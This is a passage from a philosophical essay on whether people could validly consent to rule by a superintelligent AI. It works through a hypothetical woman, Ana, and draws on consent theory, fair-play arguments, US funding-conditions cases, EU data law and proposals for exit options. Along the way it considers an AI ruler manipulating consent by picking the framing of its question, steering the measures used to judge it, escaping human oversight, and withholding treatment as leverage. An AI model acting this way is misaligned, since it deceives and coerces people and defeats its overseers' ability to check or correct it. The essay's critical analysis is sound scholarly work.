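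Requiring Ana to leave her house is different. Huemer argues that valid consent requires a reasonable way to opt out, and that opting out isn't reasonable if it means giving up something you have a right to. A host may tell his guests to help with the cleaning or go home because he owns the house, but he could ignore a guest who told him the same. Ana owned her house before anyone built the AI, so the AI may tell her to obey or leave only if it has somehow come to own the land she lives on.

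Huemer adds that conduct can show agreement to a rule only if people believe they could have avoided the rule by acting differently. A superintelligence would probably enforce a few rules, such as a ban on making plagues, even on people who leave. Ana can't consent to that ban by staying, because leaving would not free her from it.

In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Harry Beran argued that people who come of age and remain in a state, knowing what this means, consent to membership and its duty to obey. He accepted that states must therefore allow emigration, let regions secede, and set aside a "dissenters' territory" for people who can do neither. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, classes Beran among those who would let a majority in any part of a state secede, even if most of the country opposed it.

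On Beran's view, Ana's town could vote itself out of the AI's rule and keep its houses, school and hospital, which might save her some of the 7 years. If 6,000 townspeople voted to leave and 4,000 wanted to stay, an ordinary state would have to disappoint one group, because it needs a connected territory for its roads and courts. A superintelligence might not need one. If it could govern one house and leave the next alone, nobody would have to move to refuse its rule, and Huemer's complaint about Ana's house would be much weaker.

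### Otsuka's islands

Michael Otsuka's imagined archipelago illustrates how good the option to leave would have to be for staying to count as consent. In a passage the philosopher Chris Bertram quotes on Crooked Timber, Otsuka describes more habitable islands than anyone needs, with fast and cheap travel between them. Any group may settle an empty island as long as it leaves enough, and as good, for others to improve their lives to the same degree. Someone who likes none of the existing societies can found a state of one person, which Otsuka calls a "monity". Replying to readers, he adds that people who leave are fully compensated for whatever they lose, including friends.

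Otsuka thinks that under those conditions, people who stay have made even a very harsh government legitimate. He imagines settlers who want to recreate the court of Versailles and draw lots to decide who will be a duke and who a peasant, with the losers bound to accept the result.

How much Ana's situation differs from the archipelago case depends on what "full compensation" covers. If it covers only what she would have had without the AI, 7 years would be enough, and nearly all the objectors would still stay for the medicine. If it also covers the gain she forgoes, she would leave with prospects worth as much to her as 200 healthy years, and her choice would depend only on her opinion of the AI's rule. Staying would be convincing evidence of agreement only in the second case. Otsuka's wording suggests the second reading, because he requires that latecomers be able to improve their lives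 as much as the founders did. But he was writing about land, which nobody made, so his requirement may not apply to technology that people built.

Bertram doubts that even the archipelago would be enough. Divorce and bankruptcy laws release people from choices that turned out badly, and he sees no reason to deny the same release to a convert who joins a theocracy in his youth and then loses his faith. He thinks liberals will say that no state may violate certain interests, however people came to live in it. Otsuka answers that more lasting commitments need better consent, just as consent to euthanasia must meet a higher standard than consent to minor surgery.

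One reader, Robin Green, then pointed out that permanent contracts would be especially troubling if scientists ended ageing, and wondered how anyone could measure people against such a standard. Otsuka suggested that with that much progress we might also invent a machine to do the measuring. Ana's AI could do this, but it would then be judging whether she had properly agreed to be ruled by it.

### Taking the medicine without agreeing to the rule

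Locke treated enjoying a benefit as a way of consenting. H. L. A. Hart gave a different reason why benefits might create duties in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Someone who dodges a bus fare treats the passengers who pay unfairly, even if she never promised to pay. John Rawls, in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits.

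Robert Nozick answered with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns spending a day running a public-address system, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up your day, because otherwise people could impose duties on anyone by giving them benefits they didn't ask for.

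Simmons agrees about the neighbour but thinks Nozick's case doesn't defeat the principle, because the neighbour has received the entertainment without accepting it. To accept a benefit, a person must have tried to get it or have taken it willingly and knowingly. In one of Simmons's cases, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then creeps out at night to draw water from it. He has accepted the benefit, so he owes them something.

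The AI's medicine is like the well, since Ana has to turn up for her injections. But Hart's duty is owed to people who have restricted their freedom to produce the benefit, and nobody did that to produce the medicine. The AI gives up almost nothing to make it, and it would be just as good if half the stayers disobeyed every rule. If Ana is safe partly because millions of people obey a ban on dangerous research, however, she does benefit from their restraint. Yet she receives that safety as the neighbour receives the music, without having sought it and with no easy way of avoiding it.

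So the principle of fair play gives the AI little support. Other people's sacrifices did not produce the benefits Ana accepts, and she has mostly just received, rather than accepted, the benefits those sacrifices did produce. Even if she did owe these people something, she would owe them only respect for the same ban, which is far less than general obedience. She would owe the same after leaving, because the stayers' restraint would still protect her.

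### What people say when someone asks them

Blue Rose Research polled a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies regard as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. So at least 14% of the sample rejected a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say that no such AI should exist, which is close to Ana's view.

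If such an AI took charge, nearly all of these people could stay without contradicting themselves. Some would value the extra years more than their independence. Others would stay because leaving can't give them what they want. A person who pushes the button stops AI for everyone and keeps the world and the people she knows. If she leaves alone, she loses her neighbours and the AI still governs nearly everybody. Ten friends might each be willing to leave with the other nine, but not alone. All ten might then stay for the rest of their lives, although each would prefer that they had all left.

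Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording changed the size of the result but not its direction, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Blue Rose's own results vary similarly, with 67% viewing an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejecting living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

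ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) for giving prominence to a finding that 69% thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The same survey had found that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. ITIF called the question about superintelligence a science-fiction hypothetical. That worry is reasonable for any such question, since nobody has lived under a superintelligence, and a father who rejects one in a survey may feel differently when it can cure his daughter.

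Even a perfect poll would measure approval rather than consent. The 59% might agree to the AI's rule in return for its medicine without approving of it, as the tenant agrees to her rent. And even if 59% had welcomed the AI, their answers would not have bound the other 41%. Rousseau thought a majority could bind a minority only after everyone had agreed to be part of the same state.

### When the ruler can predict the answer

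Suppose the AI does ask Ana outright. It almost certainly knows her answer beforehand, but that alone doesn't undermine her consent. A man married for forty years may know that his wife will agree to a holiday in Portugal, and she still agrees freely.

The trouble begins when the AI ruler uses its predictions to choose how it asks. Suppose there are twenty honest ways to explain the proposal to Ana, none of which leaves out anything important. She would say yes after hearing six of them and no after the other fourteen. If the AI picks one of the six, it hasn't lied to her or threatened her, and she means what she says. But it could have got the opposite answer just as easily, so we learn more from her yes about the AI's choice of words than about her. People who wanted her answer to count would have to take that choice away from the AI, perhaps by having humans write the question beforehand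 and put it to everyone in the same form.

Rousseau mentions Roman senators who made a deafening noise while cursing a rival of the emperor Otho, so that the rival could never find out what each of them had said. People who feared a superintelligence could not hide in a crowd like that. If it could work out who objected from how they shopped and slept, keeping quiet would not protect them, and some might persuade themselves that they approved.

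Ana would also find it hard to know what she was agreeing to. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses a much smaller version of this problem, the use of personal data to train AI systems. An actor who lets a company record his voice for audiobooks can't foresee everything a model trained on it might say, such as a political endorsement, and he can't easily withdraw because his voice has already shaped the model. Ana could foresee even less of what 200 years under a superintelligence would bring.

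The AI's authority might also grow after she agreed to it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how a superintelligence with a strictly limited role could come to govern nearly everything. Legislatures would give it more areas to govern because it had done well with the first few, and in an emergency people would let it exceed its powers and approve this afterwards. Even if every step were democratic, someone who stayed when the AI only prevented wars would not have agreed to let it run the schools fifty years later.

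### Agreement by a wiser self

An AI that governs by idealized values might treat Ana's actual answer as unnecessary. It could predict that she would accept its rule if she knew more and reasoned better, and count that predicted agreement as her consent.

Doctors also rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious. They act on what he would want because he can't tell them. If he wakes up and refuses, they stop, even if they are sure he would agree if he had medical training. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract. The fact that people would have agreed to something may show that it is fair or good for them. That gives them a reason to agree, but they may still decline.

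Rousseau argues that an outvoted citizen remains free while obeying a law he opposed. In his view, each vote gives a citizen's opinion of what the general will is, so a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about what he himself wanted as a citizen. But Rousseau also thought that people would lose their liberty if the majority stopped expressing the general will. Defenders of the AI could make the same argument to Ana, but Rousseau's citizen, unlike Ana, has a vote, and he joined the state by a contract that needed his actual consent. The only evidence of what Ana's wiser self wants comes from the AI.

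Wiser people might not approve of an AI that ruled without asking. Hume wrote that if everyone understood their own interests perfectly, they would have submitted only to a government founded on consent and fully discussed by every member. If he was right, an AI that carefully followed people's idealized wishes might find that these include a wish for it to obtain their actual agreement.

David Estlund offers a compromise in *Democratic Authority* (2008). After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured, and he says he doesn't consent to take her orders. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to refuse consent. By the same reasoning, the AI might have authority over Ana when it forbids her to make a plague. But it is much harder to believe that it would be wrong for her to refuse to let it govern the rest of her life.

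### Authority that needs no consent

Hume thought a government could be legitimate without consent. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, but so rare that there must be another. He thought people also had a duty to obey because society can't survive unless they obey somebody. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to us. Webb gives everyday examples of duties that people have without taking them on voluntarily, such as a parent's duties to her child, which she can't cancel by withdrawing her consent to be a parent.

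If people have such a duty towards a just AI, Ana must obey the AI whether or not she has agreed to. The right to leave then does nothing to make the AI's rule legitimate. That right would be a kindness, or a precaution in case the AI turned out to be less just than it seemed.

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority suits a superintelligence even better. On this view, an authority is legitimate over a person if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. An authority can therefore be legitimate over some people and not others. Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority about the safety of drugs, since she knows more than its officials. No human would have that advantage over a superintelligence, so it might have authority over everyone on almost every subject.

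Raz sets a limit, however, because in some matters, perhaps including whom to marry, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Ana might therefore have to follow the AI's directives about infectious diseases, even though she never consented, but be entitled to ignore its directives about her friends, her faith and how she spends her time. She and the AI's defenders disagree about whether she may also decide for herself who should govern her.

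Rost thinks the service conception is the most promising route to legitimacy for such an AI, but doubts that people could tell whether it met Raz's test. They could judge the AI by its record without following its reasoning, but they would need to know roughly how things would have gone without it, and the AI might change the world so much that nobody could say. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people planned to judge it by.

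Like a superintelligence, a central bank makes decisions that most citizens can't follow, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, and they can question or replace the governor. Questioning and the threat of dismissal still work even if the bank is secretive. Rost argues that with a superintelligence all these checks would fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge the work. Better research into how AI systems reason might solve part of the problem if their reasoning is only hidden, but it would not help if no human could follow that reasoning even when it was laid out in full.

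Rost also considers the view that a government resembles a trustee, who doesn't need the beneficiaries' consent but must act in their interest. Under this view, beneficiaries must be able to judge the trustee's performance and end the arrangement. Ana could end it for herself by leaving, but she would have to give up 182 years, which is a lot to lose for dismissing a trustee.

People who left would also give stayers something to compare the AI with. Stayers could see how long leavers lived, how often they fought and whether they seemed content, which is some of the evidence that Rost fears would disappear. But the comparison would make the AI look better than it should. Stayers might assume that the 18 healthy years someone like Ana has outside are typical of life before superintelligence, when she would have had 25 if nobody had built it. The AI could make itself look better still by neglecting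 the leavers.

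## Whether the benefits can be separated from the rule

Ana would leave if she could take the AI's medicine with her. Unbundling means supplying a benefit without requiring the recipient to accept the provider's rule, and human governments do it routinely. If a Canadian tourist breaks her leg in Lisbon, a Portuguese hospital sets it, and she flies home owing Portugal only the bill. Other benefits are harder to separate from the provider's rule. Portugal can't protect her from a dishonest landlord in Lisbon unless its laws apply to both of them.

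### What leavers could take with them

Knowledge is the easiest benefit to separate. Once the AI has worked out how to make a drug, copying the instructions costs almost nothing, and people who had a copy could use it without dealing with the AI again. The AI couldn't take the knowledge back, so sharing it would give the AI no lasting power over them. But instructions are useful only to people who can follow them. A doctor in 1750 could not have used the instructions for a modern cancer drug, because he had no electricity, refrigerators or pure chemicals. Leavers would likewise need factories and years of training. The AI might also have good reason to withhold any instructions that could help someone start a pandemic.

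Other treatments might work only while a superintelligence runs them. Suppose rejuvenation requires a new mixture of drugs every day, and no human can work out the mixture. Ana would then depend on the AI for as long as she lived. It would learn a great deal about her, and it could stop treating her at any time.

Designers of encrypted messaging apps face a small version of this problem. These apps scramble messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, but an AI assistant that summarises a message has to read it too. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2025), Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues recommend running the assistant on the user's own device where possible. If it has to run elsewhere, nobody else should be able to see or use the messages, and the assistant should use them only to do what that user asks. A superintelligence could treat Ana on similar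 terms, through a machine in her village that tests her blood, mixes her drugs and reports nothing to anyone.

The machine would solve only part of the problem. No human could check that it did only what the AI had promised, and it might have to be so intelligent that leavers would still be living with a superintelligence. It would also wear out, and if the AI gave the village one machine at a time, the AI could end everyone's treatment by refusing to replace it. A warehouse full of spares would make leavers much more independent.

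Some protection reaches everyone, whether or not they accept the AI's rule. If the AI deflects an asteroid, it protects everyone on Earth and can't exclude the leavers. Protection from epidemics may require something of the people it covers. The AI might have to test travellers from a leavers' town, for example, or vaccinate its residents, but it could do this without controlling anything else in the town.

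The AI keeps Ana safe from engineered plagues by stopping people from making them, so this benefit is itself a form of rule. The AI could exempt Ana alone from the ban without much danger to anyone. But if it exempted everyone who left, any of them could release a plague that killed both those who had left and those who had stayed. The ban would therefore have to apply to people who had left.

| Benefit | Could leavers have it? | Control that would come with it |
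|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and drug designs | Yes, if they can build the factories | None once they have it, though the AI may hold back dangerous designs |
| Treatments that a superintelligence must run | Yes, through machines or a continuing service | The AI could cut off supplies |
| Protection that covers everyone in reach | Yes, automatically if they live nearby | None for asteroids, some testing and vaccination for epidemics |
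| Safety from technology that the AI bans | Only if the ban applies to them too | The ban itself, and enough inspection to enforce it |

How much Ana would gain from unbundling depends on which benefits the AI lets people take when they leave. To extend her made-up figures, suppose that she would have 200 healthy years under the AI's rule, 150 outside with both the instructions and the machines, and 60 outside with the instructions alone. The 50 years she would lose even with the machines might come from the AI stopping her from doing dangerous things, such as riding a motorcycle. If she would give up at most 100 years to be free, she would leave if she could take both, but stay if she could take only the instructions, even if they included everything the AI knew about medicine.

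### Reasons for tying benefits to obedience

Human governments usually keep their benefits for people who live under them because benefits are expensive. A country that offered free cancer treatment to the whole world would soon run out of money. This reason largely disappears if copying a drug design costs nothing and building another machine takes only a little metal and electricity. Any remaining costs would justify charging outsiders a price, but not requiring them to live under the provider's rule.

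Free-riding is a better reason, and American law on the Amish provides an example. The Old Order Amish believe that God requires them to look after their own elderly and needy, and that taking part in Social Security, the national pension system, is a sin. Congress therefore exempts self-employed members of such groups from the Social Security tax, but only if they waive all Social Security benefits and the government finds that their community provides for its dependent members. In 1976 the Tax Court refused the exemption to a follower of Sai Baba, an Indian spiritual teacher, because that faith opposed insurance but did not support its needy.

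The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of this exemption in *United States v. Lee* (1982). Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, had paid no Social Security taxes for the other Amish who worked for him between 1970 and 1977. The government billed him for more than $27,000, and he challenged the tax in court. The Court accepted that the tax violated his faith but ruled against him, because the exemption covered only the self-employed and the Constitution did not require a wider one. Social Security was then paying about $11 billion a month to 36 million people, and the Court thought the system would become unsound if people could opt out whenever they liked. It also feared many other claims, such as a pacifist asking for an exemption from the share of his income tax that pays for war.

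Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result for other reasons, but pointed out that exempting Lee would probably have saved money, because the Amish would have given up more in benefits than they withheld in taxes. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to employers and employees who both belong to such a faith.

The exemption resembles the AI's proposal in that the Amish also get out of an arrangement by giving up what it provides, but it differs in two ways. The Amish don't want the pensions, whereas Ana does want the medicine. They also give up only one programme, while keeping their farms and using the same roads, courts and hospitals as their neighbours, so the exemption is more like separating one programme from the rest than like being made to leave the society.

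The Court's two worries would hardly apply to a superintelligence. Nobody's wages pay for Ana's injections, so other people's treatment would not suffer if half of humanity left. An AI that could talk separately with each of eight billion people could also manage an exemption for each. Free-riding would matter only for rules like the ban on dangerous research, which people who leave could obey without accepting any other rules.

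The Court also thought that exempting an employer would impose his faith on his workers, who might not share it. This concern is harder to dismiss. A leaver who refused the AI's medicine for her children would similarly impose her choice on them, and they could lose more than a century of life.

Safety is a good reason to attach some conditions even to free medicine. If the AI gave leavers equipment that could make both gene therapies and plagues, it could reasonably inspect how they used it. Officials can inspect a pilot's aircraft for much the same reason, but this doesn't give them authority over the rest of her life.

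The AI could also withhold benefits simply to make people obey. This reason for tying benefits to rule gets stronger as the medicine improves, while most of the others weaken as supply gets cheaper. Someone who loses rejuvenation loses most of the life ahead of him, so the penalty is closer to a delayed execution than to a fine. A defender might still call it a gentle way to enforce good rules, since stopping the injections of a man who kept poisoning a river might seem kinder than locking him up. Ana, however, has done no such harm and only wants to leave.

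### When conditions on money become coercive

American courts have ruled on how far a government may use benefits as leverage. Congress can't order the states to pass laws, but it can offer them money with conditions. In 1984 it decided to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) explains that the Supreme Court found the condition related to the money, because both concerned safe travel, and found that the state stood to lose too little for the pressure to amount to compulsion.

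The Court reached the opposite result over Medicaid, which uses federal and state money to pay for poor people's health care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to cover everyone under 65 with an income below 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Chief Justice John Roberts (2012), in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, called this "a gun to the head". The average state could lose more than 10% of its budget. Under the ruling, Congress could still offer the new money on condition that states covered the new patients, but could not take the existing money from states that refused.

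| Who refuses | What they would lose | Share of what they already had |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota in *Dole* | 5% of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5% of its budget |
| An average state in the Medicaid case | All existing Medicaid money | More than 10% of its budget |
| Ana, who remembers life before the AI | 7 of 25 healthy years | 28% |
| Someone the same age, born under the AI's rule | 182 of 200 healthy years | 91% |

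Roberts did not say where between 0.5% and 10% encouragement becomes compulsion. If Ana's 25 healthy years were like a state's budget, those percentages would be about six and a half weeks and two and a half years, both well below her loss of 7 years. The 175 years she forgoes are more like the new Medicaid money, which Congress could withhold from states that turned it down. The AI's medicine would be more like the old money for a person who had received it since birth and planned her life around it. The longer the AI supplied its medicine, the harder it would be to justify taking it away from people who wanted to leave.

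Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Congress could have avoided the problem by repealing Medicaid and then enacting a larger programme that included the new conditions. Roberts replied that Congress would find this very hard in practice. A superintelligence could do it easily, by closing its medical programme and opening a new one the next day for people who accepted its rule. The distinction between old and new benefits therefore protects people only if something stops the ruler from relabelling old benefits as new.

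It is also unclear whether individuals could rely on the Medicaid ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) notes that the limit on coercion exists to protect the states' independence, and that some lower courts doubt whether it covers private parties. When a group of care homes said they depended on Medicare and Medicaid, a district court answered that private businesses always take part in those programmes voluntarily.

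Individuals have a different protection, the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits how far a government can use benefits to make people give up their rights. The Congressional Research Service mentions a theory that courts apply the doctrine more readily to individuals than to states because individuals have less bargaining power, especially when the government is the only supplier of the benefit. Ana's position is an extreme case because she is one person and her only possible supplier is a superintelligence.

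Two cases under this doctrine suggest what the AI could require of Ana. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid abortion counselling in family-planning projects it funded, because clinics could still offer that counselling separately. But in 2013 the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that fought AIDS abroad with federal money to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Congressional Research Service explains that this condition reached beyond the programme, because a group can't hold the government's opinion in its funded work and a different one elsewhere. By this standard, the AI could require Ana to take her injections on time and not to sell them, but not to accept its authority over everything else.

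A community's agreement might not bind Ana either. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sued two prison officers personally for damages under a law that attaches conditions to federal prison funding. The Court ruled against him because the state had accepted the money, but the officers had not agreed to the conditions. Similarly, if Ana's town council accepted the AI's medicine in return for obedience, she could argue that she had not agreed to the bargain.

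### Whether the benefit needs the condition

Requiring conditions to be related to benefits has ruled out very little in practice. Highway funds and drinking ages are related only if one describes both as matters of safe travel, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition for being unrelated to the money. A superintelligence could be much better than Congress at finding connections. Diet, work, friendship and marriage all affect how long people live, so it could truthfully say that rules about any of them were related to its medicine.

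The Court was stricter about land in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). Officials would let the owners of a beachfront bungalow build a larger house only if they gave the public a path across their property. They argued that the house would block the view of the sea. The Court ruled that the condition did not fit this purpose, since a path doesn't restore a view. The same reasoning would let the AI restrict what leavers did with a dangerous machine but not what they taught in their schools.

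European data law goes further and considers whether a service needs the condition. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to use people's personal data must be able to show that they gave it freely. When courts and regulators judge whether consent was free, Article 7(4) requires them to take "utmost account" of whether the company makes a service depend on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need.

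The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this to Facebook in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Facebook's owner, Meta, required anyone who wanted an account to let it combine their Facebook activity with data about what they did on other websites and apps. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop doing this without users' consent. The Court said that people can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but that its dominance matters because it may leave them without a real choice. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary data processing without giving up Facebook altogether, so Meta had to offer them an "equivalent alternative", if necessary for an appropriate fee.

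Later in 2023 Meta began letting Europeans choose between personalised advertising and a monthly subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million over this "consent or pay" model. The Commission acted under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service to people who won't let them combine their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let its European users choose between sharing all their data and seeing fully personalised advertising, or sharing less and seeing less personalised advertising.

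A rule like Article 7(4) would help Ana more than *Dole* would. Her marriage may affect how long she lives, but the injections work whomever she marries, so the AI doesn't need control over her marriage to treat her. An equivalent alternative would be the same medicine without the marriage rule. Meta can argue for a fee because advertising pays for Facebook, but the AI would have almost no costs to cover.

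The alternative would also have to be a good one. An AI that offered leavers only the medicine of 2025 would not be giving them an equivalent alternative. But it couldn't offer Ana all 200 years if 50 of them depend on its stopping her from taking risks. The most it could give her outside is 150 years, which is what she wants.

### An archipelago with a central government

Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world that would let people choose their rules and still keep them safe. A wizard reveals uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island, believers in unregulated business settle another, and people who want to lose weight found a community where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff lounge. Each community can govern itself as strictly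 as it likes.

The wizard finds that the islands need a central government, which Alexander calls UniGov. Every community contributes to UniGov's army, which stops them from invading each other. UniGov also prevents pollution that would harm other islands, and keeps communities from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. Its most important job is protecting children's right to leave. If a daughter of the conservative Christians is an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out the next day. Every child must also take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other islands and how to reach them.

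People can therefore leave any island but cannot leave UniGov. The right to exit depends on this, because without an army that has authority over every island, the daughter's parents could lock her in. A superintelligence could do UniGov's work, and its rule would then consist mostly of providing things that people can only have in common, such as peace and clean air. Ana might well accept such a ruler, or at least mind it much less.

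Even this small government would have to decide what counts as harm whenever one island accused another of causing it. Alexander complains earlier in the post that once a government may prevent indirect harm, people call whatever they dislike harmful and the argument never ends. UniGov would also decide what goes into the compulsory class, which is meant to give children a view of the world free of brainwashing. The Christian parents might think the class was itself brainwashing, and they would have nobody to appeal to.

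UniGov also deals with free-riding. Parents might move to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children had grown up. Alexander suggests that such people pay extra tax after leaving, perhaps to UniGov rather than to the island, so that a woman who had fled persecution would not have to support her persecutors. An AI would have little reason to charge Ana if she left after ten years of injections, because no taxpayers would have paid for them.

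Alexander doubts that a right to leave would change much in the real world. Few Americans move to Canada, although many prefer its policies, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. Separating the AI's medicine from its rule would let a leaver keep the injections, but it wouldn't remove that obstacle, because her sister might still want to stay.

### A galaxy without advanced AI

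*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes a much more complete separation, with a galaxy reserved for people who don't want artificial general intelligence (AGI). In it, Kaarel Hänni, who posts online as "kh", asks anyone who lets an AI improve itself without limit to make sure that every living person can choose to move there. Hänni opposes building such an AI and expects that it would not preserve this option even if its makers tried to ensure that it did. But Hänni thinks that people who trust an AI to rule well should also trust it to leave one galaxy alone.

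The leavers would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before advanced AI as possible. The AI would arrange their institutions to work even though many of the people who used to run them had stayed behind, which might restore a good part of Ana's 7 years. Their galaxy would be so distant that nothing from the rest of the universe, including the stayers' weapons, could affect it, so they would not need protection against outsiders. But nobody would protect them from one another. The AI would not step in even if they were about to kill themselves with an engineered plague or had set up a fascist state.

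Hänni lists several optional extras that the AI could provide. These extras would leave the AI with very different amounts of work to do in the galaxy afterwards, and so with different amounts of control.

| Extra | What leavers would get | What the AI would have to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | Better science and mathematics, and help with inventing technologies | Nothing |
| Starter technologies | Tools and perhaps medicines that they could not yet invent | Nothing, unless only the AI can repair them |
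| Optional death | Nobody dies unwillingly, or people who die wake up again there or somewhere else | Watch over every person indefinitely |
| Guardians of democracy | Protection for a democratic system | Judge whether the system is still democratic |
| A way to request services | Help that leavers jointly ask for | Respond to requests indefinitely |

Textbooks and starter technologies could add many years to Ana's life without giving the AI any continuing role. Optional death would do much more for her, but the AI would have to know when anybody was dying and be ready to intervene. Hänni points out that the guardians would face an awkward problem if the leavers decided they wanted a different system.

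Hänni is wary of all these extras, including the textbooks, because each would greatly change how human life developed. People would need time to think about how they wanted to live after one such change before they made another. Ana objects to being ruled by the AI, but Hänni also worries about its influence. Someone who shared that worry might turn down the medicine even if the AI offered it with no conditions. Hänni suggests that there could be many galaxies with different extras, so that people could choose how much help to accept. A reader objected that humanity would then break up into a million or a billion pieces.

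The isolation that keeps out influence would also take away the next generation's right to exit. On Alexander's islands, every child learns about the other communities and can get a free flight to one of them. In Hänni's galaxy, people probably couldn't even observe what had happened elsewhere. Ana's grandchildren might die at 80 without knowing that her old neighbours were still alive, and couldn't join those neighbours even if they knew. The AI could send each generation a messenger offering to bring back anyone who wanted to come, but the leavers would then be living with its influence again.

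The galaxy would also still contain a superintelligence. Leavers who were free to build anything could eventually build an advanced AI, so Hänni would have an AI enforce a permanent ban on doing so. The enforcing AI would have no other part in human life, but it would probably have to stay more capable than the humans around it forever. Many leavers might find this one law easy to live with, as people today do with laws against making nuclear weapons at home.

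Somebody would have to decide what the ban covered. Over the centuries, people might add one device after another to their brains until the devices did most of their thinking. Hänni is unsure whether the ban should forbid either this or copying a human mind onto a computer. A ban that lasted only 100 or 1,000 years would be easier to define, but it would not satisfy people who wanted to keep advanced AI out for good. Hänni expects the enforcing AI to make many such subtle decisions. If it ruled that a woman's implant was too intelligent and took it away, she could not overrule it and would have no other galaxy to move to.

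## Whether leavers must be supported

In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, Hänni proposes that the AI give leavers a planet, working institutions and perhaps some textbooks. Hänni thinks this is a natural thing to ask of anyone who brings "the end of the human era" on everybody else, though some people would call it generous, since nobody forced the leavers to go.

An exit subsidy, meaning resources or services that make leaving feasible, could be as small as a bus fare or as large as a galaxy. The table shows how four levels of support would affect Ana. The decent minimum of 40 years is only an example.

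| What the AI gives people who leave | Ana's healthy years outside | Years the support adds | Years she still gives up by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 0 | 182 |
| Compensation for being worse off than if nobody had built the AI | 25 | 7 | 175 |
| A decent minimum | 40 | 22 | 160 |
| A share of the gains | Up to 150 | Up to 132 | At least 50 |

If Ana would give up at most 100 years of life to be free, she would leave only if support gave her more than 100 healthy years outside. Neither compensation nor this minimum would change her decision, but she might still have a claim to both. Similarly, a motorist who dents a parked car owes its owner the repair, whether or not the owner planned to drive it.

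### Leaving with nothing

The case for giving leavers nothing is that they are giving up their membership, and its benefits belong to members. Someone who quits a tennis club, for example, has no claim to a share of its courts.

Canadian courts have applied this reasoning to people with much more to lose. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Interlake Colony in Manitoba had expelled several members after they joined the Radio Church of God. The law professor Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and refused the former members a proportionate share of the colony's assets. Although the colony was a prosperous farm, Justice Ritchie called it "merely an arm of the church", not a business whose members could claim its profits.

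The Federal Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), which quotes Ritchie, sets out the terms of membership in similar colonies in Alberta. Members handed over everything they owned when they joined and anything they inherited later, and they worked without pay. The colony fed, clothed and housed them, paid for their doctors and dentists, and educated their children. Anyone who left took nothing, not even what they had brought in. The case was about income tax, and the judges decided that members had no share of the profits to tax, even while they belonged, and that their only income was the value of their keep.

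Esau writes that a departing Hutterite has only the skills she has learned, unless the colony makes her a gift. The courts do insist on fair procedure. In 1992 the Supreme Court cancelled expulsions at another Manitoba colony because the members had not received proper notice. The colony then gave them notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsions, and the members left without a share of the colony where they had spent their whole lives.

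The reasoning in *Hofer* depends heavily on what members had agreed to, and Ana made no such agreement. But the expelled Hutterites had spent years building what they lost, while Ana did nothing to make the AI's medicine. So the case gives a ruler little reason to keep Ana from her own house or her town's hospital, but somewhat more reason to keep the medicine from her. Justice Pigeon, who dissented, thought that a church may make any rules except those that take away its members' freedom to change their religion, and that the colony had made it almost impossible for anyone born there to leave.

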